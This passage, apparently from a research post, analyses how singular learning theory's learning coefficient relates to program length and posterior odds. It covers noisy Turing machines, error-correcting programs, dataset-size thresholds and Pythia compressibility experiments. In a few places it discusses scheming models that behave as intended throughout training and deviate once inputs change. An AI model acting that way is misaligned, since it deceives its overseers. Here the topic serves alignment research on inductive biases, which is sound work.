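Bushnaq answered that the architecture already does this. A recurrent network can simulate a universal computer and store the simulated program in some of its weights. A shorter program leaves more weights free, so it takes up more volume under a uniform prior over weights. In the bound he had derived, K is multiplied by the number of bits per parameter, so the term containing K does not become constant-order as the parameters approach real numbers. He had not yet worked out the version for continuous parameters and growing n. He expected it to look like the free energy formula with K in place of λ, and with something like ½ log n replacing the bound's number of bits per parameter.

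Murfet replied that this would give an inequality, something like λ ≤ K, because unused code is one source of flat directions in parameter space. He and two co-authors had proved a bound of that kind for noisy Turing machines in 2021. Bushnaq agreed that his "sort of" had been a bit misleading. Both accepted that simulating a program only sets an upper limit on the lowest λ for the function it computes, because the network may be able to compute that function in another way with a lower λ. They did not settle how closely λ at a particular solution follows the length of its code. Murfet expected λ to be lower than the length would suggest in some cases, such as when a program corrects its own errors.

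They agreed on an upper limit for each λ, but this is too weak to convert code length into odds. The log-odds depend on the difference between two values of λ, and upper limits don't determine that difference.

### Later results on both positions

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that when K is large, the smallest total weight size a looped transformer needs to compute a function is proportional to K/log2 K, provided its weights have a fixed number of digits. This closely links networks to program length, but it concerns the network with the smallest total weight size for each function, whereas Bushnaq's argument is about how much of the prior each function gets.

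Musat's results on priors are partial and mostly negative. He draws all the weights independently from one distribution and lets the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights does too, the chance of drawing a network whose weights are small overall goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network drawn never outputs anything. So the link between small weights and short programs doesn't carry over easily to random networks. This doesn't refute Bushnaq, who considered a network of fixed size and did not rely on small weights. Musat also leaves open whether the networks with ever more non-zero weights might give a sensible prior over programs.

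The other paper supports Murfet's account of where the two quantities belong. Troiani and Murfet construct a program that draws a parameter setting at random from a model's prior and then generates data from it. The program fixes the setting only approximately at first and reads more random bits as it runs to refine it, so that rounding changes the log-probability of sample t by at most 1/t². These errors total at most π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, however long the program runs, so the probability it gives to any dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian value.

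Solomonoff's distribution, M, adds up the contributions of all programs, and this program is one of them. If its length is ℓ bits, M gives the data at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the program gives them. Under the usual conditions of singular learning theory, it follows that

−log M(data) ≤ n·L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

The constant contains ℓ, the length of the model's description, and λ multiplies log n, so both kinds of simplicity appear in one bound on Solomonoff's distribution. However, ℓ covers the architecture and the prior as a whole, so the result doesn't compare the code lengths of two solutions within one network. It is also only an upper bound, since other programs may predict the data better.

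### Matching on every input

The volume behind λ counts a setting as nearly as good if it does well on average over the training distribution. In September 2025 Bushnaq published a finished version of his argument, *From SLT to AIT*, that uses a stricter volume. For a reference setting w*, it counts only those settings whose log-probabilities are within ε of those of w* on every possible input. Let C(ε) be the logarithm, in base 2, of the whole prior volume divided by this smaller one. The total expected error of a Bayesian learner over n samples, in bits, is then at most

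error of w* + n·ε + C(ε)

Each matching setting loses at most ε bits per sample relative to w*, or nε in total. Matching settings make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior, so averaging over the whole prior adds at most C bits to the learner's loss. The argument does not require independent samples or a large n, and it still holds if the inputs change after training. We can choose the tolerance ε freely, and the best choice shrinks as n grows, by the same trade-off as before.

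The network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how the two volumes differ. If x₂ is always zero in training, w₂ adds nothing to λ. In Bushnaq's volume, w₂ must also be nearly right, because it matters on inputs where x₂ is not zero. Bushnaq asks whether C(ε) also grows in proportion to log(1/ε), with a coefficient like λ. He presumes this coefficient would be at least as large as λ but doesn't know how much larger.

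Some of the difference may come from how Bushnaq measures tolerance. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability ½ + w, and the reference is w = 0. The log-probabilities change in proportion to |w|, but the average excess loss in proportion to w². The exponent is therefore 1 by his measure and ½ by the usual one, even though a coin has no unfamiliar inputs.

The bound doesn't change the conversion rate, because posterior odds depend only on the data seen so far. It limits the sum of the errors but not when they happen. This matters for scheming because a learner could predict perfectly throughout training and make all of the permitted errors once the inputs change.

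Bushnaq also states two conjectures about how learning with networks compares with learning over programs, when the programs have limited time and memory:

- A learner that uses programs predicts about as well as one that uses a given network architecture, apart from the cost of describing the architecture as a program.
- A learner that uses networks predicts about as well as one that uses programs, apart from the cost of building a universal computer inside the network.

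If both were true, moving from programs to networks would be almost like switching programming languages. Bushnaq guesses that something like the conjecture about program learners holds. He thinks the one about network learners is false for architectures in general, because his definition of an architecture would include a family of polynomials, which can't simulate a computer. It might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he could not prove it even for those transformers. The proof is difficult because unused parameters must not affect the computation, whatever their values. In his attempts so far, K kept being multiplied by an extra factor, so each bit of program required more than one bit of parameter volume.

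## When does the λ term dominate, and which number counts as n?

The log-odds between two equally good solutions are Δλ · ln n plus a constant, which the conversion table above omits. Since the constant does not grow with n, the λ term dominates once n is large enough. Whether a real dataset is large enough depends on the size of the constant relative to Δλ, and on what we count as a sample.

### What the constant contains

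For regular models there is a classical formula, which Troiani and Murfet quote. The expected free energy of a model with d parameters, beyond the term n·L, is at most about

(d/2) · ln(n/2π) + ½ · ln det I + ln(1/φ)

Here φ is the prior density at the solution, and det I, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the loss curves in all directions combined. If one solution's loss curves twice as sharply as another's in one direction, its log posterior is lower by ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats. Across 100 such directions, the difference is about 35 nats, regardless of n.

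Singular models have no such general formula. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) reports no successful work on finer approximations for them, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) still describes the constant as not well understood.

Some parts of the constant are easy to identify, though. An unused parameter lowers λ by 1/2, but the constant depends on how far that parameter can move before it affects the loss. If it can move over only 1% of the prior's range, the solution loses ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is as much as a difference of 1/2 in λ contributes at n = 10^4.

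The prior density matters too. Under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ, a solution's penalty is the sum of its squared parameters divided by 2σ². Chen and colleagues used this to estimate constants for a small network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions, and whose solutions look like regular polygons. The pentagon has λ = 7 and a prior penalty of about 3.6 nats, while the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a penalty of 6.4. The hexagon fits the data better, so it should overtake the pentagon at some dataset size. The formula puts this at about 600 samples with the prior penalty included and about 445 without it. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the change came at dataset sizes between 600 and 700.

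In a large network, the prior's contribution adds up over far more parameters. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) points out that classical statistics could usually ignore the prior because models had few parameters and a lot of data. Neural networks often have at least as many parameters as data points.

### The threshold

Suppose the constant favours the more complex solution by C nats. The simpler solution then has the greater posterior mass only if Δλ · ln n is larger than C, which means

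n > exp(C/Δλ)

With Δλ = 0.5 and C = 10, the threshold is e^20, or about 5 × 10^8 samples.

| C (nats) | Threshold at Δλ = 0.5 | Threshold at Δλ = 1 | Threshold at Δλ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,000 | 150 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 × 10^8 | 22,000 | 7 |
| 50 | 3 × 10^43 | 5 × 10^21 | 22,000 |

Doubling C squares the threshold. The thresholds of 3 and 7 samples shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula is unreliable for such small n, but they suggest that a constant of this size would rarely be decisive. The odds also grow slowly past the threshold. At Δλ = 0.5, a dataset a hundred times larger than the threshold gives odds of only 10 to 1.

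Like the constant, the log log n term can outweigh the λ term, and Murfet and Troiani's warning about lower-order terms covers it too. Suppose the simpler solution has multiplicity 1 and the more complex one has multiplicity 2. The complex one then gains ln ln n nats, which is 3.3 at n = 10^12. If Δλ is only 0.1, the λ term gives the simpler solution 2.8 nats. Ignoring the constant, the simpler solution is therefore still behind after a trillion samples and would take the lead at about n = 3 × 10^15.

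All these calculations assume that a solution and its close neighbours account for most of the mass of their region. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* describes an analysis of networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), where this assumption fails. No single basin of the loss controls the free energy in the relevant regime, so comparing two values of λ would miss most of what determines the odds.

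### Many copies of one solution

The same solution can occur in many places in parameter space. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives different parameters that compute the same function. If N separate regions have equal mass, their total mass is N times that of one region, which adds ln N nats to the log of the mass. A thousand regions add 6.9 nats and a million add 13.8, regardless of the size of the dataset.

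To offset Δλ = 1 at n = 10^12, the more complex solution would need a trillion times as many equal copies as the simpler one. At n = 10^13, it would need ten trillion times as many. The same calculation applies if the N regions contain different solutions with the same λ.

Swapping neurons produces enormous numbers of copies, but most of them cancel in the odds because both solutions have them, and the remaining advantage is usually modest. Suppose a layer has 1,000 interchangeable neurons and the more complex solution uses one more than the simpler solution. The extra neuron can occupy any of the free positions, so the complex solution has at most 1,000 times as many copies, an advantage of up to 6.9 nats. If using the neuron raises λ by 1, the complex solution's log odds fall by 13.8 nats at a million samples. The reduction could be far larger for a neuron with hundreds of connections.

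### Skalse and Murfet on volume

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a post mainly about whether the theory explains why networks generalise, says "very loosely" that regions with low λ have a larger volume, and that this eventually outweighs everything else. Daniel Murfet replied that the overall volume of a region enters only the constant term. On his account, λ concerns how much information it takes to get from a parameter setting with excess loss below 1/n to one with excess loss below 1/(n + 1). He called this a "microscopic" statement about the neighbourhood of the solution, as opposed to a "macroscopic" one about large regions. Skalse answered that he also thought of λ as local, though as a kind of flatness.

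For example, suppose the excess loss is 0.01w² in a broad basin and 10,000w⁴ in a narrow one, with the same prior density at both minima. The values of w with excess loss below 0.01 span a length of 2 in the quadratic basin and only 0.06 in the quartic one. For excess loss below 10^(−10), however, the quartic basin is about three times as wide as the quadratic one.

The posterior odds follow the same pattern. At n = 10^4 they are about 10 to 1 for the broad quadratic basin, and at n = 10^12 they are about 10 to 1 for the narrow quartic one. The odds are even at about 9 × 10^7 samples, which is exp(C/Δλ) with C = 4.6 and Δλ = 1/4. Murfet is right about the limit of large n, but with less data than this, the broad basin is still more probable because of its size.

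Skalse also doubts that the points where valleys of good settings cross come to dominate in practice, because that result depends on unlimited data and an analytic loss. Even when they do, it can happen slowly. If the excess loss is a²b², a small square around the crossing, with 1% of the total area, contains about 42% of the settings with excess loss of at most 1/n when n = 10^6, and 69% when n = 10^12.

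### What counts as a sample

In the toy examples, n is the number of draws. A language model first learns to predict tokens (words or parts of words) in a large body of text. It may then train on preference pairs, in which a rater has chosen the better of two answers, and on reinforcement-learning episodes, in which it is rewarded for completing tasks. So n could be the number of tokens, preference pairs or episodes. The numbers below are round figures for illustration.

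| Unit | n | Nats per unit of Δλ |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10^13 | 29.9 |
| Chunks of 10,000 tokens | 10^9 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement-learning episodes | 10^7 | 16.1 |
| Preference pairs | 10^5 | 11.5 |

Counting n in chunks instead of tokens doesn't change the posterior odds. A setting's weight depends on n times its average excess loss, and a chunk of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 times the excess loss of an average token, so the product is the same in both units. Counting chunks lowers the λ term by 9.2 nats per unit of Δλ and raises the constant by the same amount, so the choice affects the result only if the estimate ignores the constant, as rough estimates do. Chunks are, however, closer to the independent samples that the theorem assumes, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

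Separate stages of training have different losses, so their samples have to be counted separately. A parameter setting's weight depends on a sum over the stages, in which each stage contributes its number of samples times its average excess loss per sample. If a parameter affects only the loss on preference pairs, the trillions of pretraining tokens don't constrain it, and the relevant n is the number of pairs.

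The same reasoning applies to behaviour that training rarely tests. Take the network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose x₂ is non-zero in only a fraction f of the samples. The excess loss from an error in w₂ is f times as large as it would otherwise be, so w₂ contributes a factor of (nf)^(−1/2) to the mass, where w₁ contributes n^(−1/2). With a trillion samples, of which one in a million tests w₂, this parameter lowers the log of the mass by 6.9 nats instead of 13.8. If no sample tests w₂, it doesn't lower the mass at all, as we saw when x₂ was always zero. So samples that don't test a behaviour don't count towards n for the parameters that control only that behaviour. For scheming, the relevant samples may be a tiny part of the total, since a schemer behaves like the intended model in almost all of training.

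### Repeated data and temperature

If every document appears k times in the training set, the total loss is k times as large, and a posterior based on that total treats each document as k samples. The repeats add no information about the distribution the documents came from, and they multiply the sampling noise in the total loss by k, so a correct Bayesian calculation would count each document once.

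This overcounting is a special case of a tempered posterior, which weights each setting by its prior density times e^(−nβL), where β is the inverse temperature. Repeating the data k times is the same as setting β = k. Settings get little weight when their excess loss exceeds about 1/(nβ), so nβ replaces n in the λ term, and the conversion rate becomes ln n + ln β.

Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over the posterior, often predict better with β above 1. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) identifies the key cause as data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training examples, such as mirrored photographs. In its experiments, the effect vanished without augmentation. The paper suggests that augmentation gives the model more data, so a narrower posterior may be reasonable.

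*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues from theory and experiments that raising β can correct for errors that augmentation introduces into the likelihood. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), raising β helps more when the altered copies add more information about the source of the data. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* also reports this benefit with curated data and with random sub-samples, so a useful β above 1 doesn't always mean that there is more data than the nominal n.

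For 50,000 photographs with 100 altered versions each, a sensible n could be anywhere from 50,000 to 5 million, so the rate would range from 10.8 to 15.4 nats per unit of Δλ.

In reinforcement learning, β is harder to avoid. Elliott and colleagues treat a whole episode as one sample, including episodes from earlier versions of the agent. They reweight each episode by how likely the candidate agent is to take the recorded actions, relative to the agent that took them. Regret replaces the loss, but rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every reward doubles the regret, which has the same effect on the posterior as doubling β. So the number of episodes doesn't determine the conversion rate until someone chooses a scale for the rewards.

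### How much an error in n matters

Because n enters through its logarithm, misjudging n by a factor of 1,000 changes the log odds by 6.9 nats per unit of Δλ. At n = 10^12, that is a quarter of the λ term. The same error changes the odds by a factor of 32 if Δλ = 0.5 and by a factor of 10^15 if Δλ = 5.

Such an error cannot change which solution the λ term favours, but it can move n across the threshold. With C = 10 and Δλ = 0.5, the odds are 1.4 to 1 for the simpler solution at a billion samples and 22 to 1 against it at a million.

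### Why the growth stops

So far the parameters have been real numbers. A computer stores each one as one of finitely many values, so the network has finitely many possible settings, each with positive prior probability. Once n is so large that only the best-fitting settings have non-negligible posterior weight, further samples cannot change the odds if those settings all predict them equally well.

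Suppose one solution leaves a parameter unused, another needs it to have a particular value, and the computer stores it as one of 65,536 evenly spaced values (16 bits). For the simpler solution, all of these values are equally good. For the more complex one, the number of good enough values shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) until only one is left, at around n = 2^32, or four billion samples. The odds then stay at 65,536 to 1 in favor of the simpler solution, a factor of two for each bit it leaves free, as under Solomonoff's prior. With 8 bits the odds would stop growing at about 65,000 samples, and with 32 bits at about 2 × 10^19. Real number formats space their values unevenly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

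An advantage that comes from flatness alone can disappear. If we restrict w to a grid with a spacing of 0.001 and compare the minima with excess losses w² and w⁴, the odds for the quartic minimum first rise as before, to 32 to 1 at a million samples. They peak at about 40 to 1 near three million, when a single grid point has almost all the mass of the quadratic minimum. The mass of the quartic minimum continues to concentrate on fewer grid points, so the odds fall to 18 to 1 at n = 10^8 and 6 to 1 at n = 10^10. Eventually almost all the mass of each minimum is on a single grid point, and the odds are about even.

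The log n term persists for every n only if the grid becomes finer as data arrive, as it does in the program Troiani and Murfet construct. In their two-parameter example, the program fixes each parameter to within a cell of width 1 for the first sample, 1/2 for the second and 1/8 for the third. By the millionth sample, the width is 2^(−39).

Murfet accepts that, as n grows, the discreteness of stored weights must eventually affect the posterior. He compares using the continuous theory for n well below that point to using differential equations to describe sound in a solid, which works even though the solid is made of atoms.

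The odds settle at a fixed ratio only if the best grid settings in the two regions fit equally well. Rounding will usually leave one of them with a slightly higher loss, and this difference, multiplied by n, eventually dominates the odds.

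## Does a shorter description mean a smaller λ?

Simplicity arguments usually give reasons to think that one solution has a shorter description than another, but the conversion rate applies to differences in λ. A shorter description plausibly goes with a smaller λ, since a shorter program leaves more of a network's parameters unused. We can check this in the noisy Turing machines that Murfet and Troiani study, where each program has both a length and a λ.

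### Programs as points in a continuous space

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of current symbol and state, giving the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal machine can run any such program by reading the table from a second tape.

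Tables form a discrete set, so a program has no neighbours that are nearly as good. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, made the set continuous by replacing each entry of the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. Each time the universal machine reads an entry, it samples a value from that distribution. They motivate this with the physics of computer memory, which never holds a code in a perfectly definite state. An ordinary program is the special case in which every distribution puts all its probability on one value.

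The parameters near a program are the probabilities of misreading its entries. With three symbols and two states, the table has six rows. The universal machine can misread each row in five ways (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions), so there are 30 parameters, all zero at the program itself. All tables in the space have the same number of rows, so a program's length here means the number of entries it uses.

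The data are inputs paired with correct outputs. Near a correct program, the excess loss is proportional, up to constant factors, to the square of the probability of a wrong output, averaged over inputs. Murfet and Troiani obtain this result by assuming a little random noise in the outputs.

### The cost of a bit

For simplicity, suppose each entry has two possible values. Each entry is then one bit of code, and the machine can misread it in only one way. A bit's contribution is the amount it adds to λ.

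A bit is unused if the program never reads it on any input in the training distribution. As long as the machine reads the other bits correctly, changing an unused bit has no effect on the output. An unused bit therefore adds nothing to λ, like an unused parameter in a network.

We can find an upper limit on how much the used bits add to λ by measuring a box of settings with low excess loss. Let each of the u used bits have an error probability of at most r, and let the unused bits have any error probability. The output can be wrong only if the machine misreads a used bit, so the chance of a wrong output is at most a constant times r, and the excess loss is at most a constant times r². The box fills a share of the space proportional to r^u. If r is proportional to ε^(1/2), with a small enough constant, the excess loss stays below ε and the share is proportional to ε^(u/2). So λ is at most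 u/2, and each used bit adds at most 1/2. Clift and colleagues relate λ to Kolmogorov complexity in this way, measuring complexity by the symbols and states that a program uses.

A bit is critical if misreading it once can make the output wrong on some training input. If every used bit is critical, each adds exactly 1/2 to λ, because every misreading increases the chance of a wrong output. Among such programs, the shorter one therefore has the smaller λ.

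### Programs that correct their own errors

Murfet told Bushnaq that he expected a program that corrects its own errors to have a lower λ than its length would suggest. Suppose a program reads one bit several times during a run and still gives the right output if the machine misreads that bit up to s times. The machine misreads this bit with probability w each time and reads all other bits correctly.

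1. A wrong output now requires at least s + 1 misreadings.
2. The misreadings are independent, so for small w the chance of a wrong output is about A·w^(s+1), where A is the number of harmful patterns of s + 1 misreadings.
3. The excess loss is proportional to the square of this, w^(2s+2).
4. A parameter whose excess loss grows as w^(2k) contributes 1/(2k) to λ, so the bit costs 1/(2s+2).

If no pattern of s + 1 misreadings is harmful, the program tolerates more than s errors and the cost is lower still.

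For example, a program might read a bit three times and take the majority value. If each read is independently wrong with probability w, the majority is wrong with probability 3w² − 2w³, which is about 0.0003 at w = 0.01. The excess loss is then proportional to w⁴ for small w, so the bit contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

Murfet first published the idea in a note, *Simple versus short* (2024), with a weaker upper limit of 1/(s+2). The note expands the squared error in powers of w and shows that every term up to w^(s+1) vanishes, but further terms vanish too when s is at least 1. The coefficient of w^t is a sum of products, each pairing an order-j derivative of the output probabilities with one of order t − j, and these derivatives are zero up to order s. A product can only be non-zero if both orders are at least s + 1, so the first non-zero term is w^(2s+2) or higher. The note's limit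 is correct, but looser than necessary for such s. Murfet has since called the treatment in the later paper much better.

| Misreadings tolerated (s) | Limit in the 2024 note | Cost from the squared error | Reduction in log-odds at n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10.0 bits |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.0 bits |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3.3 bits |
| 9 | 1/11 | 1/20 | 1.0 bit |

The last column uses the squared-error cost and leaves out the constant term. With a million samples, a bit in this model lowers the log-odds by one bit, as it would under Solomonoff's prior, only if the program tolerates nine misreadings of that bit. With a trillion samples, the program would have to tolerate 19.

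Murfet and Troiani prove a more general upper bound for several bits. If only a chosen set of D misreadings is allowed, and the program gives the right output after any combination of up to C of them, then λ is at most D/(2(C+1)). The box argument gives the same bound, because when each error probability is at most r, the excess loss is at most a constant times r^(2C+2) and the volume of the box is r^D. For a single bit, D = 1 and the bound is 1/(2C+2), as calculated above.

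No program can correct every misreading. If, at its last step, the machine misreads which state to enter, no step remains to correct the error. Murfet and Troiani therefore state their limit only for a chosen set of misreadings, and point out that it does not by itself limit λ in the full space.

### A longer program with a smaller λ

*Simple versus short* mentions an easy way to add error correction, which is to run the whole program several times and take a majority vote. This needs more running time and some extra code to organise the runs and count the votes.

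For example, a program with 100 used bits, all critical, has λ = 50. A longer version runs the same 100 bits of code three times and adds 20 bits that take a vote among the results. Suppose that misreading any one of the 20 can ruin the output, but misreading one of the original 100 ruins only one run, which the other two outvote.

We can then use a box with sides of two lengths, r² for the error probabilities of the 20 voting bits and r for those of the original 100. A wrong output requires either one error among the 20 or two among the 100, so its probability is at most a constant times r², and the excess loss is at most a constant times r⁴. The box's volume is r^(40+100) = r^140. If r is proportional to ε^(1/4), the volume is proportional to ε^35, so λ is at most 35.

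The two programs compute the same function. The longer one needs 20 more bits of code, but its λ is lower by at least 15. Solomonoff's prior would favour the shorter program by a factor of 2^20, or about a million to one. In the noisy-code model with a million samples, the λ term favours the longer program by at least 299 bits.

This example is idealised because it assumes that 20 voting bits are enough and that the runs don't interfere with one another. A faulty run might overwrite something on the tape that the next run needs. Murfet and Troiani warn that errors in the voting mechanism are a further problem, and the calculation allows for these by counting the full 1/2 for each voting bit.

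Redundancy alone does not lower λ. Suppose a program stores three copies of a critical bit and uses the majority value. A wrong output requires errors in two of the copies, so each copy contributes 1/4 to λ. Together they contribute 3/4, more than the 1/2 from a single copy. Rereading one stored bit works better because it reduces the effect of errors without adding a parameter.

### A small program in detail

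Murfet and Troiani work through a program that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. The program begins in the "reject" state and moves right past each B. When it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stays there. They run it for two steps on the six inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB.

Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never change the output if they occur once and alone. These include all 12 ways of writing a wrong symbol. The six harmful ones are four wrong next states and the two wrong directions after reading a B in the "reject" state. If only the 24 harmless misreadings can occur, the general limit with C = 1 gives λ ≤ 24/4 = 6, half of the 12 we would get by counting 1/2 for each. For all 30 misreadings, the box from the voting example gives λ ≤ 6 × 1/2 + 24 × 1/4 = 9, compared with λ = 15 for a regular model with 30 parameters.

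λ also has a lower limit. Murfet and Troiani find that the loss curves upwards in only four independent directions, because some of the harmful misreadings affect the same input and could offset each other. But offsetting them would require a negative error probability, so within the space of noisy programs all six harmful misreadings raise the loss, and λ is at least 3.

Misreadings that are harmless alone can produce a wrong output together. On the input A, the program should write an A and switch to "accept". If it writes a B by mistake, it next uses the row for reading a B in the "accept" state, a row it otherwise never uses on these inputs. A misreading there can produce a wrong output. If the two error probabilities are a and b and the machine reads everything else correctly, the excess loss is proportional to a²b². This is the earlier case of crossing valleys, with λ = 1/2 and multiplicity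 2, so the two entries together add no more to λ than one critical bit does.

Murfet and Troiani also look at a second program for the same task, which Clift and colleagues found by sampling from the posterior. They compare the two programs in only one direction, the wrong next state after reading an A in the "reject" state. This direction adds 1/2 to λ in both programs, so the comparison doesn't show that programs for the same function can differ in λ, although the voting example does. Murfet and Troiani use the term "structural Bayesianism" for the general view that Bayesian updating can favour one algorithm over another even if both always make the same predictions.

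Whether neural network training favours error correction is an open question. *Simple versus short* suggests one possible example, the "backup heads" in language models, which take over when researchers disable other components.

### Compressibility in the Pythia models

We can't directly measure the length of a trained network's program, but we can measure how coarsely its parameters can be rounded before its predictions get much worse. Urdshals and colleagues compared this with estimates of λ in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, for each model, checkpoints (copies saved during training) from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable.

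Their main method was quantisation. They limited each parameter to a range from −m to m and rounded it to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, choosing m to minimise the loss. They then looked for the smallest number of intervals at which rounding raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A checkpoint that needs more intervals is harder to compress. To estimate λ, they sampled parameter settings near the trained ones and measured how much higher the loss was on average.

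Checkpoints with a larger estimated λ tended to be harder to compress. Over a large range of training steps, the relation was close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), but the fits exclude checkpoints outside that range. At step 90,000, the quantisation method failed altogether for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters. The lines also fitted less well when Urdshals and colleagues set m to the size of the largest parameter instead of searching for the best value.

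They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the models:

- **Factorisation** replaces a large matrix of parameters with a product of smaller ones. Models with a higher estimated λ mostly had to keep more parameters, but for the largest model the relation levelled off late in training. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that a tolerance of 0.5 may be too low for that model, since its loss curve bends at an increase of between 1 and 1.5.
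- **Random noise** in proportion to each parameter gave the expected result, with less tolerance for noise at higher λ. Noise of the same size for every parameter gave no clear pattern, probably because the parameters change in size during training.
- **Pruning**, here the removal of randomly chosen attention heads followed by some retraining, gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

These results support a link between λ and compressibility, but less strongly than one might think from the R². Estimated λ rises during training for most of the models, and plots of compressibility against the training step look much like the plots against λ, so any other quantity that grows steadily during training might fit equally well. The comparisons are also between earlier and later versions of one model, which have different losses, while the conversion rate applies to two solutions with the same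 loss.

The size of the effect doesn't match the theory either. At a tolerance of 0.5, the rounding rule described earlier gives about λ bits for a whole model. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, which would mean less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per parameter even in the smallest model. But even rounding each parameter to one of two values takes one bit per parameter.

This gap has several possible causes. Urdshals and colleagues consider their estimates of λ unrealistic for large networks and sensitive to the sampling settings. Ordinary rounding also uses more bits than necessary, as in the two-parameter valley. Finally, the rule describes the limit of small ε, and at ε = 0.5 the terms it leaves out could easily dominate.

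It isn't entirely clear which relation is linear, because Urdshals and colleagues describe the line in terms of bits in one place and intervals in another. The rule predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals. The two relations can't both be exactly linear, although the difference would be small over a short range.

The experiments also don't establish how λ relates to program length. Quantisation measures how precisely we have to specify a network's parameters, which is close to what λ measures by definition. A network could run a short algorithm whose parameters need high precision, or a long one that tolerates coarse rounding.

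### No fixed rate between bits and λ

Even in the noisy-code model, how much a critical bit adds to λ depends on the noise in the outputs. Murfet and Troiani mix a small amount of noise, μ, into both the true outputs and the predictions, which makes the excess loss grow as the square of the error probability. Without this noise, a program that gives a wrong output with probability p has an excess loss of −ln(1 − p), or about p. A critical bit would then add 1 to λ instead of 1/2, and a bit for which the program corrects up to s errors would add 1/(s+1).

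With noise of one in a million, these doubled values would apply until the dataset reached about a million samples. Murfet and Troiani suggest that μ could be too small to notice in an experiment, in which case the doubled values would be the relevant ones. Because all the values double, the longer program in the voting example would still have the smaller λ.

The choice of universal machine also matters. Murfet and Troiani know of no limit on its effect like the one for Kolmogorov complexity. They describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part. The internal structure of the skipped part would then not affect the shape of the loss.

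No fixed number therefore converts bits of description into units of λ. If one solution is 10 bits shorter than another, and every used bit is critical and adds 1/2 to λ, the shorter solution's λ is smaller by 5. If the longer solution uses its extra bits to correct errors, it can have the smaller λ instead. So before we can convert an advantage in description length into posterior odds, we need to know how each solution uses its bits, or estimate each λ directly.

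## What if the simpler solution fits the training data slightly worse?

The conversion rate applies to solutions with the same training loss. Often the simpler of two solutions will fit a little worse, because it leaves out details that the other one gets right. Let the loss gap Δℓ be the average training loss per sample of the simpler solution minus that of the more complex one. The free energy contains the loss multiplied by n, so at equal multiplicity the log-odds in favour of the simpler solution become

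log-odds = Δλ · ln n − n · Δℓ + constant

However small the gap, the loss term eventually wins, since it grows in proportion to n.

### The peak and the reversal

If we ignore the constant, each additional sample adds about Δλ/n nats to the log-odds in favor of the simpler solution through the λ term and subtracts Δℓ through the loss term. These effects balance at n = Δλ/Δℓ, where the log-odds peak at Δλ · (ln(Δλ/Δℓ) − 1). The log-odds then fall back to zero where n/ln n = Δλ/Δℓ, and beyond that point the more complex solution has more posterior mass.

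Suppose Δλ = 5 and Δℓ = 0.001, which means that the simpler solution typically gives the correct output a probability about 0.1% lower.

| n | Δλ · ln n | n · Δℓ | Log-odds for the simpler solution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 1 | 33.5 |
| 5,000 | 42.6 | 5 | 37.6 |
| 20,000 | 49.5 | 20 | 29.5 |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 57.6 | 100 | −42.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 69.1 | 1,000 | −930.9 |

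At the peak, the odds are about 2 × 10^16 to 1 for the simpler solution. They later reverse abruptly relative to the size of the dataset. Near n = 54,500, the log-odds fall by about 0.0009 nats per sample, so about 6,600 more samples take the odds from 20 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution to 20 to 1 against it.

The sample size at which the odds reverse depends on the constant. It is about 43,400 if the constant favours the more complex solution by 10 nats, and about 65,400 if it favours the simpler one by 10 nats. If the constant favours the more complex solution by more than 37.6 nats, the simpler one never has the higher posterior probability. Even with no constant, the same is true when Δλ/Δℓ is below about 2.7, because n/ln n is never smaller than that.

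The odds in favour of the simpler region peak at about the sample size where the two regions predict new samples equally well. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, gives a formula for the expected loss on a new sample when we average predictions over the posterior. For a single region, this is the population loss of the region's best setting plus about λ/n. The simpler region therefore predicts better as long as Δℓ is less than Δλ/n, which in the example means up to 5,000 samples. Between 5,000 and 54,500 samples, the more complex region predicts better but still has less posterior mass, because the odds also reflect how well both regions predicted all the earlier samples. Watanabe notes that the region with the most posterior mass need not be the one that generalises best.

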